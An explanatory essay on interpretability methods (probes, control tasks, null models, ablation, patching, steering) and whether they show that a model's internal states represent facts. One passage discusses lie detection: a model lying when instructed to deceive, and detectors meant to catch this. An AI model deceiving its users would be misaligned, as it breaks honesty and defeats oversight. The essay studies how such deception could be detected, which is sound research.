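# Whether explanations of AI model internals can verify that representations correspond to facts

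## Two questions in one: is the explanation right about the model, and is the model right about the world?

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained model. Much of this work ends in a claim that a particular pattern of activity inside the model represents a particular fact. Researchers have made such claims about the grammatical number of a word, the state of a game board, the relations between colours and the truth of a sentence. People would like to rely on these claims to find the cause of a model's errors or to check whether its answers match what it has computed. But the researcher may be wrong about what the model computes, and even if the researcher is right, the model may be wrong about the world.

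### What there is to look at inside a model

Most of this research concerns language models built as transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) illustrates the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists pass through many layers of computation, and the model then converts the final list for the last token into probabilities. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

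The numbers that the network computes at one of these stages, for a given input, are an activation. There are often thousands of them per token, so researchers treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each layer changes the vectors in two steps. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "in" comes to carry something about "New" and "Orleans". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network of a simpler type, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out some rescaling, as

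h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l and h₀ for the embeddings. The running total is the residual stream. After layer 20 it equals the embeddings plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added in twenty layers. Later layers get their input from this total, which makes it a natural place to look for anything the model has worked out along the way.

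A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the activations alone. The simplest kind is a direction in the space of activations, and its output depends on how far along that direction an activation lies. An intervention is a change to an activation, made to see how the model's output changes. Both are easy to carry out because researchers can read and change every number in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a strange feature of the field that such complete access has not brought understanding.

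Machine learning researchers often use "representation" as a synonym for "activation". Every network has representations in that sense, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that the word then no longer makes a useful distinction. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses a narrower sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation helps explain a system's performance because the system would have failed the task if it had not represented the property in question. A representation in this sense is an internal state that stands for something because the model uses it as information about that thing. Some activations may not meet this definition, so whether a given activation is a representation is a question of fact.

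### Faithful explanations and accurate representations

Suppose a researcher reports that a direction in the residual stream encodes whether a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" is true. Sentences of this form are common in the field, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) has a dataset of them, including true ones such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and false ones such as "The city of Baghdad is in China".

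An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which requires more than predicting the model's outputs. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and return the same result, so a description of one method can predict the other program's output without describing how that program works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model agree on outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps closely match the model's activations layer by layer. They define explanatory faithfulness as a matter of degree, over a stated range of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, because a fluent and persuasive account can miss the computations that produced the output.

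A representation is accurate if its content matches the world. If a state in the model represents that Paris is in France, that state is accurate because Paris is in France, regardless of how a researcher explains the model.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar distinction for models that scientists train on natural phenomena. They write f ← h\* ← g\*, where f is the true function behind the phenomenon, h\* is the trained model that approximates it, and g\* is an explanation that approximates the model. We check h\* against f by comparing predictions with outcomes, and g\* against h\* by examining only the model. Perfecting one check does not improve the other, and Oh and Jin argue that even both together cannot establish how the phenomenon works, because neither takes the phenomenon's structure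 as an input. A model might place most cities in the right country by matching the spelling of their names to a language, and a faithful explanation would reveal this, but that would not show that spelling determines where cities are. They call a good h\* "reliable", which describes the model's predictions as a whole. Accuracy, as used above, describes single internal states, so a model that is reliable about cities in general can still represent one of them in the wrong place.

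### One model, two cities

An imaginary model treats both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as true. It is wrong about Bissau, which is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. Here "treats as true" means only, following Herrmann and Levinstein, that the model tags the sentence internally and uses the tag, along with other information, to arrive at its output. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether real language models do anything like this.

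Suppose this model's residual stream contains two directions. The verdict direction carries the tag, and later layers use it. The pairing direction varies with how often the two place names occur together in ordinary text, which is often for "Paris" and "France" and seldom for "Bissau" and "Congo". Later layers don't use the pairing direction when the model judges a sentence. A researcher then claims that the model encodes truth in one of these directions.

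| Direction announced | Sentence | Reading | Model treats it as | In fact | Explanation | Model's representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Paris is in France | true | true | true | faithful | accurate |
| Verdict | Bissau is in Congo | true | true | false | faithful | inaccurate |
| Pairing | Paris is in France | true | true | true | unfaithful | accurate |
| Pairing | Bissau is in Congo | false | true | false | unfaithful | inaccurate |

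The explanation based on the verdict direction is correct for both Paris and Bissau, but the model is right only about Paris. Its mistake about Bissau is what someone trying to repair the model would want to find. Harding gives a hypothetical example of the same kind, in which a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher's explanation is correct only if the model has made that mistake.

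The Paris case doesn't reveal the pairing direction's error, because reading, model and world all agree there. On Bissau, the pairing direction's reading matches the atlas but contradicts the model. Anyone who grades the two directions against an atlas will therefore give the pairing direction two out of two and the verdict direction one out of two, and will wrongly choose the pairing direction.

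*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), the source of the Bissau sentence, counts this among the flawed assumptions of research on truth probes. Researchers train a probe on "true" and "false" labels that reflect what people know. The model may classify the same sentences differently, and there is no simple way to look up how. It may also classify a sentence as neither true nor false, as it might if Bissau never came up in its training. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allow for this with two thresholds, ζ and ξ. If K is what the model has retained from training, a sentence φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ, as false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ, and as neither if both probabilities fall short. A probe with only two possible outputs has to label the "neither" sentences true or false, which wrongly suggests that the model classifies them that way.

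The atlas is still of some use. Herrmann and Levinstein require, among other things, that a belief-like state be accurate on sentences the model should get right given its training. They reason that true representations are supposed to help explain why models perform so well, and that interpreters of an unknown language also start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things. This seems sound for simple facts, since a direction that classifies "Paris is in France" as false in a capable model is a poor candidate. But both directions pass that test, so agreement on easy sentences can only rule out candidates, and choosing between those that remain requires other evidence.

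The difference matters for lie detection, one of the main intended uses of such probes. To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, even if it is true. If the imaginary model answers "Congo" when asked where Bissau is, it makes an honest mistake, but if it answers "Guinea-Bissau" when instructed to deceive, it lies even though the answer is true, because the answer contradicts what the model treats as true. A detector that tracked the facts would flag the mistake and miss the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) therefore defines lying relative to the model's default belief, meaning the answer it gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. It also discards questions on which the default answer is wrong. This ensures that the model has the knowledge a detector is meant to recover, but it removes cases like Bissau, which would show whether a detector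 tracks the model's beliefs or the facts.

### Descriptions and tests

A descriptive explanation reports what an internal state was observed to correlate with, but includes no test that could have refuted it. An example is "On these thousand sentences, activations lie further along this direction when the sentence is true." This explanation can be correct even if the model does not use the direction.

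The claim is testable only if it rules something out. If the model judges sentences by this direction, then moving the activation for "The city of Paris is in France" to the "false" end should make the model deny that Paris is in France. If the answer stays the same, that counts against the claim. In the imaginary model, the verdict direction would pass this test and the pairing direction would fail it, although the same description fits both for the Paris sentence. Some tests don't require an intervention. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron studied on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "It responds to doctors" and "it responds to men" fit the neuron equally well until someone tests it on a sentence about a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor.

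Lee and colleagues ask that claims about model internals be falsifiable, meaning that targeted tests or interventions could in principle disprove them. They take up an earlier complaint by Leavitt and Morcos that heatmaps and similar pictures build intuition without offering a hypothesis that could be refuted. Descriptions are still useful as a source of hypotheses, but they become harmful when their wording goes beyond the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested,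 but may not yet call this the refusal mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers identify every published claim as descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and state which alternatives remain open.

### What the claim has to satisfy

A claim that a state inside a model represents a certain fact has five conditions to meet.

1. The activity carries information about the fact, so that someone who had only the activations could predict it better than by guessing.
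2. The model uses that information, so that changing it changes what the model does in the way the claim implies.
3. No rival account of the same activity fits the evidence equally well.
4. The state can be wrong, which means that there could be cases where it stands for something that is not so.
5. The state follows the fact itself and not something that usually goes along with it, such as how often people repeat a sentence.

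Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation correspond to the first, second and fourth conditions. Joshi and colleagues discuss the third as identifiability. The fifth addresses a concern raised by Herrmann and Levinstein, who observe that many other properties coincide with truth on any dataset that researchers can label with confidence.

Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once. That information alone doesn't determine which of them the cell represents, or what would count as an error.

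Yetman leaves out the fourth condition, arguing that errors don't always lead to failure. For example, a map of Toronto that gets the highways right and everything else wrong will still serve a driver who stays on the highways. This shows that an inaccurate representation can support success, but not that a state could represent a fact without being able to get it wrong. If no state could be wrong, calling one accurate would be uninformative.

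A state could satisfy all five conditions across thousands of cities and still represent Bissau as being in Congo. An atlas would then be enough to show that the model is mistaken, because we would already have answered the harder question of what the state stands for.

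## Carrying information: what it shows when a fact can be read off the activations

Researchers usually use a probe to test the first condition, that the activations carry information about the fact. Probes succeed so easily, and for so many reasons, that most of the work since 2019 has gone into finding out what their success shows.

### Training and scoring a probe

To probe a model for the truth of sentences about cities, a researcher runs each sentence through the model and saves the activation at one place, such as the last token at layer 12. The model itself stays unchanged. An atlas then supplies a label for each saved activation, "true" or "false". In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the simplest probe computes

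ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers adjusted in training, and g turns the result into a probability for each label. With two labels, W amounts to a single direction. Researchers call this a linear probe. They also use MLP probes, which put one or more hidden layers between activation and answer and can therefore pick up more complicated patterns.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one sentence is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.81 gives 0.3 bits, and 0.01 gives 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The researcher averages the loss over sentences kept out of the training set, and Harding counts a probe as successful if this average falls below some threshold. Many papers report accuracy instead.

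If sentences about Paris occur in both the training and held-out sets, the probe can memorise something about Paris from the training labels and use it in the test. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, guarded against this by ensuring that the words carrying the property never appeared in both sets.

### From a loss to a quantity of information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property Z and activations h it is

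I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

H(Z) is the entropy of the property, the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activations. H(Z|h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the sentences are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activations also determine whether each sentence is true, H(Z|h) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

Nobody can compute H(Z|h) directly, because that would require the true probability of each label given each activation, p(Z|h). The probe supplies an estimate, q(Z|h). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the probe's expected loss into two parts:

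expected loss = H(Z|h) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is never smaller than H(Z|h), and it follows that

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − expected loss

For the balanced set of sentences, a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits about whether a sentence is true. In practice this bound is an estimate, because the test set is finite. If the set is unbalanced and 90% of the sentences are true, H(Z) is only 0.47 bits, so the same loss gives a lower bound of about 0.17 bits.

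The bound can show that information is present in the activations, but not that it is absent. If a second probe gets the loss down to 0.1 bits on the same activations, the lower bound rises to 0.9 bits, because the first probe missed some of the information that was there. A probe with a loss of 1.2 bits gives a lower bound of −0.2 bits, which is true of any activations because information can't be negative.

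Harding adds that the information belongs to the activations as a set. A single activation, such as the one for "The city of Bissau is in Congo", carries no mutual information by itself, because a fixed value cannot reduce uncertainty. It is informative only relative to a way of decoding the whole set.

### The sentence already holds the information

A model computes its activations from the input, and processing can lose information about a property but cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues use this principle, the data-processing inequality, to show that activations never hold more information about a property than the sentence does. They also argue that activations hold no less. If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so no information has been lost.

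In 2020 it was an assumption, though a mild one, that different inputs give different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this for transformer language models, showing that it holds when a network receives its random starting weights and that training preserves it. The paper also reports billions of tests on six language models, which found no two inputs with the same activations, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so the only difficulty is computing the input text efficiently.

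Anyone with an atlas can tell that the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract, and an ideal reader already knows the geography. By this measure, the sentence carries the full bit about its own truth, and so do a network's activations if the sentence can be recovered from them. This is true even of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about Africa.

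Some of the atlas's information also enters through the probe's training labels. The researcher chose to sort the sentences by truth, but sorting them by continent or by the length of the city's name would also have produced a probe, often a good one, from the same activations. The labels can also lead the probe to a direction the model doesn't use, just as grading against an atlas favoured the pairing direction over the verdict direction that the imaginary model uses.

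### Random labels and the selectivity score

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "the" might be tagged as a plural noun in every sentence. They drew the random tags so that each was about as common as in the real data. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

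Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
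| Untrained recurrent network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Accuracy on real tags varies by at most one percentage point across the five rows. But the large MLP probe does almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo has sorted words into parts of speech. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowers its accuracy and nearly quadruples its selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not reliably improve selectivity.

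The last two rows show why this matters for comparing layers. The untrained network used random weights to mix ELMo's ready-made word vectors. Probes on ELMo's second layer are hardly more accurate than probes on this network and slightly less accurate than probes on ELMo's first layer, but they are the most selective of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the other two rely on the identity of the word, which is easier to read there, while a probe on the second layer has to use information ELMo derived from context.

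Pimentel and colleagues rejected Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has learned the task. They argued that the two are the same in terms of mutual information, because a probe can only learn a task from activations that carry the information. On their view, one should always use the most accurate probe available, since it gives the tightest bound on the mutual information. They also objected to the control task, which gives "love" the same tag in every sentence, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible solution to such a task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memory.

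*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a related difficulty two years later. It replaces the separate classifier with a prompt to the model, and this method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, yet another of the paper's tests ranked the method best. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that random tags cannot be in the activations, which fails because the activations contain the word and the word determines its random tag.

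Pimentel and colleagues used a different baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They compared these vectors with the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, and called the difference in information the gain. For English parts of speech, the entropy of the labels, H(Z), was 3.61 bits. The best probe had a loss of 0.23 bits on BERT and 0.39 on fastText, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(Z). BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did so in all eleven, but by at most about 12%. The true gain cannot be negative, yet the measured gain on parts of speech was negative in some languages, which shows that even carefully tuned probes can be far from ideal.

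Both sides seem to be right about their own question. If the question is whether the activations contain the information, Pimentel and colleagues are mathematically right. But then the answer is known in advance to be yes for anything the sentence determines, so the experiment is pointless. They accept this and conclude that probing should measure how easy the information is to extract, which is close to what Hewitt and Liang were trying to do.

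### Measuring how easy the information is to extract

How easily information can be extracted from activations depends on the decoder. Harding points to usable information, a version of mutual information introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2020, which counts only what a chosen family of decoders can extract. For linear probes, it is the drop in loss from the best guess made without the activations to the best linear probe that sees them. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as the model computes. The model's layers may make information usable to a linear probe much as a translator makes a foreign sentence usable to a reader who doesn't know the language.

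Like a probe, a model's later layers have to extract information from the activations, and Harding treats probes as stand-ins for how those layers might do it. This is a better reason to prefer simple probes than a general taste for simplicity, since there is some evidence that later layers often read information linearly, and a deep MLP probe may extract something that none of them could. The reason is only as strong as that evidence, though, and a model that stores a property in nonlinear form would unfairly fail a linear test.

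*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, scores a probe on its complexity as well as its accuracy. The score is the total length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender can transmit a probe and then correct its mistakes. A large probe that memorises thousands of random tags takes many bits to describe, so it scores badly even if its accuracy is high. *Pareto Probing* (2020) measures accuracy and complexity separately and examines the trade-off between them, because either measure alone is easy to game. A large enough probe can reach high accuracy on almost anything, and a trivial probe can score well on simplicity without being accurate.

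All of these methods compare one set of activations with another, or one property with another. None specifies how easy a property must be to extract before it counts as something the model has worked out.

### Properties the task did not need

Even when a small probe can easily extract information from a model, the model may not use it. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training models on a task for which a property was useless, then probing for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some models on 69,652 sentence pairs, taken from a standard collection of 392,702, in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it could not help a model decide. They trained other models on the same number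 of pairs from the full collection, then probed both groups for tense using new sentences, half of which were in the past tense.

Probe accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the property was useful for the network's training task. For one recurrent network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.93% of the time after ordinary training and 82.79% after training on past tense only, against 50% for guessing. Results were similar for other networks and for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

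Much of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, tense accuracy in the same network fell to the low sixties in percent, but it remained above chance and about equal in the two groups.

They then used an artificial task that they fully controlled. The inputs were pairs of strings of the letters a and b, and the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks retain it when they have room. Giving the probe more capacity did not consistently improve its accuracy, so the probe's power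 did not explain the result.

These networks are small and older than the chatbots in use today, so the exact percentages should not be applied to them, but the argument does not depend on those percentages. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues gives a reason to expect incidental information in large transformers too, since they also keep the whole input. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a failed probe can be more telling than a successful one, though a failed probe cannot show that the information is absent. It can show that the information is not available in a form that this kind of probe could use, which counts against the claim that a later layer of the same kind uses it.

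### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found places in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are entirely random. It takes 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averages each layer's activations over the words of a sentence, and looks for correlations with whether the review is positive or negative. Several correlations would be statistically significant if each were considered alone. A simple probe on the same activations also predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences with some success.

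Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe is harder to dismiss because its success is probably real. Words such as "wonderful" and "awful" get different vectors even in a random network, and the probe can learn from the labels which ones go with positive reviews. Its success therefore reflects a pattern in film reviews and doesn't show what BERT has learned.

The paper's remedy is to replace chance as the standard of comparison. A null model is a network known to lack the mechanism in question, here one with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B such networks and computes

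p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 null models, a trained model that beats all of them gets p = 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven of them match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, it used 1,000 sentences and the ordinary trained BERT. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common tag.

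The third probe concerned geography. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, and had taken this as a sign that the model contains a map of the world. The paper repeated one of these experiments on Pythia-160m, a small open model, and measured success by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. The embeddings alone, before any layer processed them, gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

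The trained layers therefore add geographical structure, or at least preserve it better than random layers do. But much of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings for the names. Training produced those embeddings too, so the comparison does not show that the model as a whole learned little geography. Testing that would require a null model whose embeddings are also random. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, where a layer that fails the test may still carry the information but has added nothing detectable to what random processing of the same words would leave.

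### How researchers judge probes in 2026

Researchers disagree about whether probing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to recover the algorithms a network runs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, report that researchers now often include it. Barez and colleagues (2026) exclude probing when it is used alone, because it establishes a correlation but doesn't show whether the model depends on the information. They advise researchers to prefer simple probes, compare them with probes on random representations, and consider description length. They also recommend checking the result with particular care if an MLP probe succeeds where a linear one fails.

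Researchers still use control tasks despite the objections to them, mainly because they now design the tasks around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that position doesn't help tell those activations apart. The paper scores probes by AUROC, which measures how well they rank successes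 above failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes scored higher than their shuffled-label controls. The average gap was 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, at 0.284, on Llama 3.1 8B.

Comparison with null models takes little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, and that shuffling labels requires no new networks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows how clear the results of such checks can be at best. It trained small networks on tasks with known intermediate steps. One task was parity, which requires tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes for the running answer were right at least 99.97% of the time, while control probes on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

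A result like that rules out memorisation by the probe, and a comparison with random networks can rule out information that was already in the input. Neither shows that the network uses what the probe found, which is Harding's next criterion. The pairing direction in the imaginary model could pass all these checks even though later layers don't use it, because a linear probe can read it and a network with random weights would not have it.

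## Being used: what it shows when changing an activation changes the output

A probe can show that a model's activations separate true sentences from false ones, but not whether the model uses that information. To test this, researchers change an activation partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and look at the output. Researchers in other fields test for causes the same way, but the test is harder in a neural network because one vector carries many kinds of information at once, and because later layers may respond to a change that no real input would produce.

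### Ablation, patching and steering

An ablation removes something. The researcher runs the model on an input, sets one component's output to zero or deletes the part of an activation that lies along a direction, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If h is the activation and v a direction of length one, deleting the direction gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v

where v·h measures how far h lies along v. The researcher then measures how much worse the model does at its task. A drop shows that the deleted part mattered on these inputs, though perhaps for some reason other than the property the researcher had in mind. If performance stays the same, the model can do without the deleted part, but it may still use that part when it is there.

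Patching, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with one from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The researcher can also patch a single direction:

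h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here A is the Eiffel Tower run and B the Colosseum run. Only the position along v changes.

A positive result from patching is more specific than one from ablation, because the researcher predicts a particular new answer, and damage alone would seldom produce "Paris". But the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum also differ in age, shape and country, so the patch may have carried over everything the model associates with the Eiffel Tower. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect would avoid this problem. Harding notes that such pairs are hard to construct outside toy settings, and that the method assumes the model correctly represented the input the patch came from. If the model still answers "Rome", the component may play no part in the answer, or other components may supply enough information about the Colosseum to outweigh the patch.

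Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, h′ = h + αv, usually at every token the model generates. The researcher then checks whether the text changes in the intended way. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this on four models, using 210 open-ended prompts and ten simple topics such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. They measured how often the topic appeared in the output and had another language model grade the text for coherence. Success varied between topics and models, the interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

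Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model's activations move along it when the model writes about coffee without steering. When steering fails, the researcher may just have chosen a poor value for the steering strength α, since a small value can have no effect and a large one can ruin the text.

### When a model counts as using information

Under Harding's criterion, a model uses the information its activations carry about a property if reducing that information, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, makes the output worse in a way one would expect.

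Since nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, probes again stand in for them. Harding counts every probe that predicts the property well and that could plausibly resemble what the later layers do. An edit a satisfies the *ablate* condition if, for every such probe g,

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. If a probe gives 99% to "true" before the edit and 70% afterwards, its uncertainty has risen from 0.08 to 0.88 bits. The condition covers every plausible probe because information often lies along several directions. An edit that confuses one probe may leave another untouched, and if the later layers resemble the second, the output will stay the same and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the model does not use the information.

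The *control* condition protects against the opposite mistake. For every other property Y, the probes for Y should give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit:

KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

Finally, the output has to get worse in the way you would expect from losing the deleted information. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1% as the next word after "The man with the children". If it represents the subject as singular, deleting that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50%. If the edited model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it may do worse on its task, but it still has the information that the subject is singular.

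The control condition is the hardest to meet in practice, partly because the directions that represent different properties can overlap. In the imaginary model from the first section, the verdict direction carries the tag that later layers use, and the pairing direction carries only how often two place names occur together. Suppose the cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.6. If an activation lies 10 units along the pairing direction, deleting that direction also lowers the reading along the verdict direction by 6 units. The model's judgements may then change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using the pairing information. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions.

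Researchers also can't train a probe for every property, and they may not have thought of the one that matters. In Harding's example, an edit removes information about whether the nouns in a sentence are singular or plural, but it also scrambles information about which word depends on which, without anyone noticing. The model then rates the singular and plural verb forms as about equally likely, as predicted, but possibly because the dependency information was scrambled.

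Harding proposes several partial remedies. Researchers can keep edits small and compare them with random edits of the same size. They can also try the edit on inputs where the property should make no difference, since a change in the output would suggest that the edit damaged something else. If two properties usually occur together, researchers can look for inputs where only one is present. Harding accepts that if there are no such inputs, it can be indeterminate which property the activations represent. The criterion is an ideal that experiments approximate to different degrees.

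### Information that a model carries and does not need

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran an early large test of use in *Amnesic Probing*, asking which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. For each property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the activations, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

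Deleting directions could harm the model regardless of what information they carried, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives the results for sentences in which the word BERT had to predict was not masked, which is why its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word prediction, random directions deleted (%) | Word prediction, property deleted (%) |
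|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase far more accurately than chance, but deleting that information slightly improved the model's word prediction. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for deleting the same number of random directions. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much deletion hurt prediction.

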